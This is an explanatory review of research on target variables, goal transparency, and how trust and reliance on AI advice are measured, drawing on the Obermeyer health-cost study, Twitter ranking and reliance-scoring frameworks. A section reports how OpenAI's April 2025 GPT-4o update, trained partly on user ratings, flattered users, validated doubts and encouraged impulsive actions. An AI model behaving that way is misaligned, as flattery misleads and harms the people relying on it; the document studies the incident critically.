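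### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The paper studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health needs. A score in the top 3 per cent automatically marked a patient for a programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider one. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

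The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending would have found little wrong.

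But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. They had more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Judging by earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to about a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

Both findings are true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers for poorer patients, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore tend to score a Black patient lower than an equally sick White one, even with no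 data on race. A more accurate model would have kept the bias, because the bias was in the quantity it predicted.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data with the same method, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
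|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients who would qualify automatically, to 26.7 per cent. People more often quote the study's estimate that removing the bias would raise the share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but that comes from a simulation. The simulation starts with the original algorithm and swaps healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin are equally sick. It uses each patient's actual health, which a hospital doesn't know in advance, so the 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

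Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those they enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84 per cent.

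This is unusually good evidence that the goal matters, because the data and the method stayed the same while the target changed. But it only covers who would get help, and nobody measured whether the new target made patients healthier. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy that leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always those who would benefit most from the programme.

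The study also counts against the strictest version of the human-centred thesis, which says that a badly chosen goal removes all the benefit. The 3 per cent of patients whom the cost model ranked highest still had 10.5 per cent of all active chronic conditions, about 70 per cent of what the health model captured. A programme using the cost model would have been less useful and much less fair, but it would still have reached many sick people. The case better supports the idea that work on the goal can be worth the effort. The new target required knowledge of health care and some experiments, but no new modelling technique.

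### How a team arrives at a target

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because insurers record it well and the programme existed partly to save money. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, show how a series of sensible steps can lead a team to a target like this. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company and conducted more than 50 interviews there.

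CarCorp, a pseudonym for one of the company's subsidiaries, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant, but settled on whether a dealer could finance the person. Because dealers had different rules, the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists didn't have enough examples to train a model.

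They turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. By law, CarCorp couldn't get anyone's exact score without their consent. It had rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads, but some were self-reported, and its suppliers used different ranges. The business analysts then proposed a simpler approach. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the model only had to sort people into two groups.

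By this stage, a score above 500 was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether the person could get finance, which was a proxy for quality. The new target didn't work either. Many people scored between 476 and 525, and the models could tell which of them were above 500 only slightly better than chance. The team didn't know whether more data would help, so it decided not to buy any, and the company halted the project two months later.

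Changing the target would also have changed who had a chance of getting a loan. A matching model would have sent most people to some dealer, but it would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. A cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, though dealers might have considered people above it whom they would normally have turned away. Passi and Barocas don't think either is obviously fairer. They found that the team never openly debated the question, and that the available data, the cost and the ease of modelling had much more influence on the choice. This is one abandoned project, but they saw similar patterns in others at the company.

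CarCorp's difficulty seems to be common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) argues that most tools and teaching materials assume people decide what to measure and then collect suitable data, whereas data scientists often have to reuse existing data. The poor match that can result is one of the recurring faults that Wang and colleagues criticise.

People who know the work can sometimes spot a mismatch between a system's goal and their own that accuracy figures don't show. Guo and colleagues cite a tool that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. It predicted whether a child would later enter foster care or be reported again. The workers objected that these events come long after serious harm has begun, while their priority was to find children in immediate danger. They rejected the tool in cases where they saw this conflict.

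Software can now try out many targets quickly, which might help teams find a better one or might tempt them to pick whichever is easiest to predict. Guo and colleagues tested this with 20 students who had some training in machine learning. Each student used a survey of college students during the pandemic to define two targets, one for harm to academic performance and one for harm to social and emotional life. In one task, students chose survey questions that seemed relevant, and the software showed how well a model could predict the resulting target. In the other, the software suggested changes to the target and ranked them by how well a model could predict each version.

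With the ranked suggestions, the students' models scored higher on the usual accuracy measure (0.773 against 0.737), but their targets covered fewer of the relevant themes (45 per cent against 57 per cent). Three other measures of relevance were lower too, though not significantly. The students were also more satisfied with these targets and found them easier to choose. With four measures and only 20 people, one significant difference (p = 0.029) is modest evidence. The students acted as both data scientist and expert, and a real expert might have been less swayed by the accuracy figures. Still, the result fits CarCorp's experience. A team under pressure can easily favour accuracy over relevance because only accuracy comes with a number.

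### Systems that learn from users' reactions

Social media feeds and chatbots produce their own training data, because each user's reaction to one item helps determine what the system shows next. Reactions are easy to collect in large numbers, but people may react strongly to things they don't value.

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of ranking showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each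 person followed. Participants then rated the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order.

Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally a small effect). For political tweets, they liked the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier (0.75) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. It therefore did well on a measure that mattered to the company, but users gained little overall and were worse off with its political tweets.

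The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study compared the two lists at a single point in time, so it can't show lasting harm. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that changes to the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. What people say they want is therefore another proxy, at least if the purpose includes a healthy public debate. Breaking ties in favour of tweets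 without such hostility greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. A platform chooses from far more than 20 tweets, so its results could differ.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem that affected ChatGPT in April 2025. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write answers, score them with several *reward signals*, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The weighted mix of signals acts as a target variable. For an update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a new signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

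OpenAI believes that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes in its GPT‑4o update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published no figures and made several other changes in the same update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much user ratings contributed to the flattery.

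OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none measured flattery. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the model. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the metric had the same weakness as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

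Passi and Barocas describe the same problem in policing. If developers both train and test a model on arrest records, they can't learn from the test that arrests are a biased measure of crime. Someone has to compare the model with a measure from another source, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they looked at blood tests instead of bills. OpenAI's expert testers provided a similar but less precise comparison, and the company has since said it will block a release over concerns like theirs even when the figures look good.

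### What a developer can disclose

Making a target public might help people notice when it goes wrong. But "transparency" can refer to several kinds of information, and each would have had a different effect in the health-cost case.

| What the developer discloses | In the health-cost case | Would it have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system finds patients who need extra help | Not by itself |
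| Objective | The model predicts next year's total medical spending | Yes, to a reader who knew the purpose and doubted that spending reflects need |
| Performance | Black and White patients with the same score cost about the same | No, and it would have been reassuring |
| Reasoning | One patient scored high because of, say, two recent hospital stays | Probably not |

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its cause because they had access, which they describe as unusual, to the algorithm's objective as well as its inputs and outputs. With only the scores and health records, they could still have found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. But they would have had to guess why, and a wrong guess might have led to changing the model when the problem was the target.

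Disclosing the objective isn't enough by itself, however, and is most useful when outsiders can also test the system against its purpose. A Twitter user who knew about the ten kinds of engagement might have suspected that the feed favoured angry tweets, but it took a survey of 806 people to measure how far the feed departed from what users wanted.

### Agents that show operators their goals

Experiments on showing people a machine's goals began well before chatbots, in military research on operators who supervise several robots at once. In 2014 Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model*, which describes three levels of information that an agent (a program that makes plans and recommends actions) can show its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current goals, plans and actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including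 the constraints it works under, and level 3 adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the idea in a simulation. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission and was sometimes wrong. They performed better and trusted the agent more as the display added the agent's reasoning and then the outcomes it expected, and their workload didn't increase.

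Later work suggests that more information can also hinder users. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was often wrong. Access to the agent's reasoning improved their decisions and made them less inclined to accept bad suggestions, but their performance fell when the display gave still more detail.

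Both experiments are better evidence about showing an agent's reasoning than about showing its goals. In Mercado and colleagues' study, every version of the display included level 1 (goals and plans), so the study tested only the effect of adding further information. Wright and colleagues varied only how much of the agent's reasoning people saw. Operators plausibly benefit from seeing an agent's goal, but neither experiment compared operators who could see it with operators who couldn't.

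### OpenAI's Model Spec

A general-purpose chatbot has no single target variable that its developer could publish in a sentence. OpenAI instead publishes the Model Spec, a long document about how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior" and argues that the public needs a clear framework like this as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

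According to OpenAI's summary, an earlier version of its Model Spec set a warm, empathetic and helpful default conversational style and gave guidance on formatting, covering bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. In October 2026 the company announced a reorganised version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and dropped much of the guidance on style. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the basis for the rest. Models should serve what people value, and should normally treat people's instructions as the best evidence of it, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. OpenAI argues that no set of instructions can cover every situation, so more capable models need to use judgement.

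The Model Spec mainly discloses purpose, meaning what OpenAI wants from its models. Its list of values doesn't show which reward signals the company trains them on or how much weight each one has, and that weighting was the problem in the GPT-4o case. The Model Spec also doesn't report performance, so someone has to test separately whether a model behaves as the document describes.

The change from detailed guidance to values makes it harder for outsiders running such tests to establish that a model has departed from its intended behaviour. They can easily check whether a model follows a rule about bullet points, but to check whether it shows care, they first have to decide what would count as care, which is the problem of construct validity again. Even so, OpenAI may well be right that values are a better guide to behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

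### Whether a visible goal helps

The GPT-4o update shows that a developer can state one goal and unintentionally train for another. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery at the time, but OpenAI's training made the model sycophantic. Anyone relying on the published document would have been misled about the model's behaviour. OpenAI accepts that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and says that strong tests must back them up. The document was still of some use because it set a public standard that the update failed to meet. Without that standard, OpenAI could have described the change as a matter of taste.

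Disclosure can also help people game a system. CarCorp relied partly on credit scores that people reported about themselves, so an applicant who knew about the 500 threshold could have claimed a score of 510. If a health system gave extra help according to the number of chronic conditions, a hospital could record more diagnoses to get more of its patients into the programme. The risk is highest when a developer publishes an exact objective and people can easily change the data that go into it. A statement of purpose gives them much less information to exploit.

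Keeping a target secret only partly protects against gaming, however. Milli and colleagues suggest that Twitter users may have learned to write the kind of content the algorithm rewards, and anyone can do that by watching which posts spread. People with a lot to gain will probably work out a hidden target first, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Some responses to a known target are also welcome, as when a borrower pays off debts to improve a credit score. None of these studies measures how much gaming results from disclosing a target, so developers have to judge the risk case by case.

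A goal can also be visible for years without anyone correcting it. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, evaluated how accurately ten widely used health algorithms predicted costs. One of them was the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues later studied. People in the industry could therefore see that the algorithms were predicting costs, and many thought this was the right goal. The problem became clear only three years later, when researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

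In other cases, the target suits the purpose, but people object to the purpose. Passi and Barocas describe how US colleges estimate the smallest discount that will persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition and split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees. Over four years, the college earns an extra $240,000. A model that predicts how applicants respond to a discount suits a college that wants more revenue. Applicants who learned about the model could see that the college was using financial aid to raise money, but they would still need a way to make it change its policy.

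## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust for a given task, whatever people believe about it. *Reliance* is what people do with the system's output, which is behaviour an observer can record. A hospital with a good sepsis model gains nothing if its nurses ignore the alerts, and may do harm if they act on every one.

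Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add two conditions. First, people trust a system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a *contract*. A credit-scoring model might predict defaults well and still discriminate by race, so asking whether it is trustworthy only makes sense if the question specifies what it is trusted to do. Second, trust requires risk. A loan officer who depends on a credit score can lose money if the borrower defaults. Someone who already knows the answer and has nothing to lose may agree with a model without trusting it.

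People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of a factory worker who believes a robot will stop before hitting anyone, although it has no such safety feature. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a bank customer who doesn't trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

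Trust and reliance are only loosely correlated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how far participants said they would rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. Their ratings explained about 18 per cent of the variance in how often they followed it (r = 0.425). Some of the remaining variance is probably due to questionnaires measuring attitudes imperfectly, but a designer could not predict behaviour well from the ratings alone.

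### Students who trust one source and use another

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of answers to electrical engineering questions, one from a human source and one from an AI system. Some answers were correct and others contained a common misconception. The first pairs had no labels. In later rounds, the researchers labelled the sources, sometimes deliberately swapping the labels. The students chose the answer they preferred, explained why, and talked about where they go for help.

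Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI because they had taught the material before, but seldom asked them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They considered AI less accurate, mentioning invented facts and weak mathematics, but used it much more because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called it "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

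With eight volunteers, the study can't show how common this is. It also relies on the students' own accounts of where they went for help. "Trust" may also cover two things. The students trusted teaching assistants to know the answer, but not to think well of someone who had to ask. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, these are different contracts, and the students trusted the chatbot more on the second contract. The study therefore supports the claim that trust in a source's accuracy doesn't settle whether people use it, more than the broader claim that trust and reliance are independent. This still matters for designers, because a warning about invented facts won't help much if a student already knows about them and has nobody else to ask.

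### Calibrated trust

The standard account of how much people should trust a machine comes from research on industrial automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that people need trust to guide their reliance on a complex machine because they can't fully understand it or foresee every situation it will meet. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which matches what the system can do and so changes with its trustworthiness. Overtrust leads to *misuse*, where people rely on automation for things it can't do, and distrust leads to *disuse*, where they reject automation that would have helped. Lee and See mostly write as if people either engage the automation or don't, but note that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a nurse who gets a sepsis alert might order one more test before deciding.

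To find out whether someone's trust is calibrated, a researcher has to measure both the trust and the system's performance. Many studies measure only the trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that it had no performance data. It instead asked users whether they thought their trust matched the system's capabilities, but people who trust a system too much would presumably also answer yes.

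In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about ChatGPT's *hallucinations*, false statements that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used such chatbots, 49 per cent said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Some also said they trusted the chatbot less when more was at stake, which the paper treats as calibration. One participant trusted its information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80 per cent if it had to be correct.

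However, a chatbot doesn't become less accurate just because the user has more to lose. Users who sensibly check its answers more carefully when the stakes are high are changing how much they rely on it. The survey also didn't measure how accurately ChatGPT answered these people's questions. The 49 per cent could include people who had always expected mistakes as well as people who trusted it too much.

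### Trust with the right cause

Trust can match a system's abilities by luck. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a polished interface, so a user who trusts the model because the interface looks professional will often be right. But their trust won't fall if the model gets worse. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

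This is a stricter and more useful standard than a match at a single moment, because developers often update their models. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was close to an accidental version of the test, because trial users seemed to like the worse model, although liking a model is not quite the same as trusting it. The test's practical weakness is that people need enough experience with the changed model to notice the difference, so even well-founded trust might barely change in a short experiment.

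Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first to trusting a doctor who cites respected studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on a record depends on how well the model was evaluated. The Epic Sepsis Model's reported AUC gave hospitals a reason to trust it, but an outside evaluation did not support that trust.

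A single accuracy figure can also hide when a model is likely to be right. Suppose a credit model is right half the time overall, but is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. A loan officer who knows this can make good use of the model. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell *when* it will be correct, which is different from believing that it performs well overall.

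### Scoring reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. They conclude that ratings of trust or confidence don't necessarily show whether people do, so researchers have to measure people's behaviour. Researchers traditionally count how often people's final answers agree with the model when it is right and differ from it when it is wrong.

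The trouble with this method is that people may have agreed with the model before they saw its advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, show them the model's advice, and then let them change their answer. They count only the cases where one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

switch score = cases where the person switched to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the model right

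hold score = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the model wrong

The paper calls these *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. Each runs from 0 to 1, and someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

For example, suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions that have two possible answers.

| First answers | Cases | What the person does after seeing the advice | Right final answers |
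|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds in 4, switches in 6 | 4 |
| Only the model right | 30 | Switches in 24, holds in 6 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

The switch score is 24/30, or 80 per cent, and the hold score is 4/10, or 40 per cent. The person alone would have got 60 right and the model alone 80. If the person had always distinguished good advice from bad, they would have got 90 right. The advice helped the person a great deal, but accepting it every time would have helped slightly more.

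The traditional method produces a different result for the same behaviour. The person's final answer matches the model in 74 of the 80 cases where it was right, and in 16 of the 20 where it was wrong, so the method gives an overreliance rate of 80 per cent. But in ten of those 16 cases the person had made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so the advice misled them in only six. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the traditional method and ten used switch and hold scores. The other two used a more detailed scheme that also records whether the advice helped or harmed. Overreliance figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

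Schemmer and colleagues tried out their scores in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right about half of them. Participants who saw only the model's answer had a switch score of 30 per cent and a hold score of 72 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high hold score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

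Together, the two scores suggest otherwise. A hold score of 72 per cent means that people switched to the model's answer in 28 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. They switched in 30 per cent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They would have done about as well by switching at random in three out of ten disagreements. The difference between the two switching rates is a better measure of how well people tell good advice from bad. It is only about 2 percentage points here, compared with 20 (80 minus 60) in the 100-case example.

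The experiment is also another case in which reliance differed between groups but trust ratings barely did. A second group, which also saw explanations, had a switch score of 39 per cent, but its average trust rating was 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.45 for the first group. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer, so they had very little to lose. If trust requires risk, researchers can use experiments like this to measure reliance but can't learn much about trust from them.

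### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

In the 100-case example, the person scored less than the model alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more, but they also accepted most of its wrong answers, which suggests the opposite. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published experiments. (This is a different group from the Guo and colleagues who studied target variables.) They resolve it by separating how *often* people follow a model from *which* of its recommendations they follow.

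The *reliance level* is the probability that the person goes with the model when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's first answer).

In the example, the person and the model disagree 40 times and the person follows the model 30 times (24 rightly and 6 wrongly), so γ is 75 per cent. A person with perfect discrimination would also follow the model 30 times, but always rightly. The person in the example therefore relied on the model exactly as often as they should have, and lost all 12 points by misjudging when to follow it.

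Guo and colleagues ask what an ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the model as often as the real person did. The gap between the best possible score and this constrained score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from relying on the model too much or too little overall. The gap between the constrained score and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from not telling good advice from bad. The table applies this to four people who face the same 100 cases.

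| Person | Switches when only the model is right (of 30) | Holds when only the person is right (of 10) | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 24 | 4 | 75% | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Always follows the model | 30 | 0 | 100% | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Switches rarely but always rightly | 12 | 10 | 30% | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| Fairly cautious and sometimes misled | 18 | 6 | 55% | 74 | 8 | 8 |

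The distinction matters because each loss needs a different remedy. The person who rarely switches needs to trust the model more. Telling the person in the example to trust the model more or less would miss the point, because what they lack is a way to tell which answers are wrong. (In the paper, researchers divide both losses by the most that the person and the model could gain by working together. Here that is 90 minus 80, or 10 points, so the person in the example lost 1.2 times the possible gain.)

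Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the model more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow the model on.

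The ideal level of reliance depends on what the person could have known. In the 100-case example, only someone who knew the answers could score 90. If nothing about the 40 disagreements shows who is right, the best policy is to follow the model every time, because it is right in 30 of them. The ideal reliance level is then 100 per cent instead of 75, and a person who follows the model 75 per cent of the time is relying on it too little. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit from hindsight and a lower one from patterns that a person could have learned, and they report that their conclusions hold with either limit.

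### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these scores depend on someone eventually knowing which answer was right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers took calibration from industrial automation, where it fits, and applied it to many decisions it doesn't suit.

Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance and the hiker takes the path, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool's measurement was perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't settle whether taking the path was a good decision. It might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

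Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a *small world*, such as a lottery, people know every possible outcome and know, or could in principle find out, the probabilities. In a *large world*, they can't list all the outcomes and may not even know all their options. Calibration assumes a small world. It needs a right answer to compare the advice with, but in a large world nobody can say in advance, for example, which path won't lead to an injury. It also needs a stable standard, but advice can change what a person wants. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs may come away with a new idea of what a good job is. Finally, calibration treats the decision as fixed except for whether to accept the recommendation. People can also handle uncertainty in other ways, such as following a rule or taking small steps, and a reliance score doesn't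 compare these with asking the tool.

Other researchers have similar doubts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 publications on AI in health care, points out that words like "overtrust" imply a universal standard for how much people should trust.

Part of the objection is about poorly chosen goals. The hiker's tool found the shortest path when the hiker needed a safe one, and the health-cost algorithm had the same fault. A doctor who trusted it only as much as its accuracy at predicting spending justified would have had calibrated trust in the wrong prediction. Researchers who treated spending as the right answer could have counted a doctor as underrelying for enrolling a sicker patient with a lower score. They can fix this by scoring people's decisions against a better outcome,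 such as health, but that doesn't help when there is no agreed outcome.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline reply that nobody can call a decision bad without a standard. They argue that researchers should judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast has decided well even if it doesn't rain. To judge decisions this way, researchers have to specify the possible outcomes, the available actions, the information people get and how they will score each result. They must also tell participants enough to work out the best choice, because otherwise each participant may be solving a different problem.

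By this standard, much of the evidence on reliance is weak. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those did so only in some conditions. The other studies can still show, for instance, that people were more accurate with a model than without one, but not that people decided badly. Hullman and colleagues want researchers who reject this standard to justify an alternative just as rigorously, or to describe what people do without criticising it.

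Benk and Sokol answer that Guo and colleagues' framework works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled", while in a large world settling the problem is the hard part. They take the finding that most studies are underspecified as support for their view. If researchers treat every study outside the framework as mere description, they exclude the decisions that matter most. Benk and Sokol would instead judge the process, by asking whether people considered their goals and chose a suitable strategy. They admit this is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success.

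Both sides accept that reliance scores make sense only for well-specified problems. They disagree about how many real-life problems are well specified, and neither has tried to measure this. Sepsis alerts and loan decisions fit fairly well, because the hospital or lender later learns much of what happened. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job, are not well specified. Benk and Sokol make a good case against using reliance scores for those questions, but they haven't yet offered another measure developers could use.

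## What moves people's reliance towards the right level

Almost anything that makes advice look better or worse will change how often people follow it. Helping them accept good advice and reject bad advice is much harder, and most remedies designers have tried only change how often people follow advice overall.

In the influential study *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people recommendations from a model about as accurate as they were, on tasks from three datasets. The recommendations improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the model alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. There, anything that makes people agree with the model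 more often will improve their results.

*Cognitive forcing functions* are features that make people think before they accept advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less, and those who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited most.

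### Explanations and sources

LLMs usually give reasons for their answers, whether or not the user wants them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how those reasons affect people's reliance. In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them which answers were right.

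| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Participants agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the overall level of agreement. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants.

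Sources seem to have helped mainly the minority who opened them, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but didn't click and 20 per cent for people without links. People who click may be more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question.

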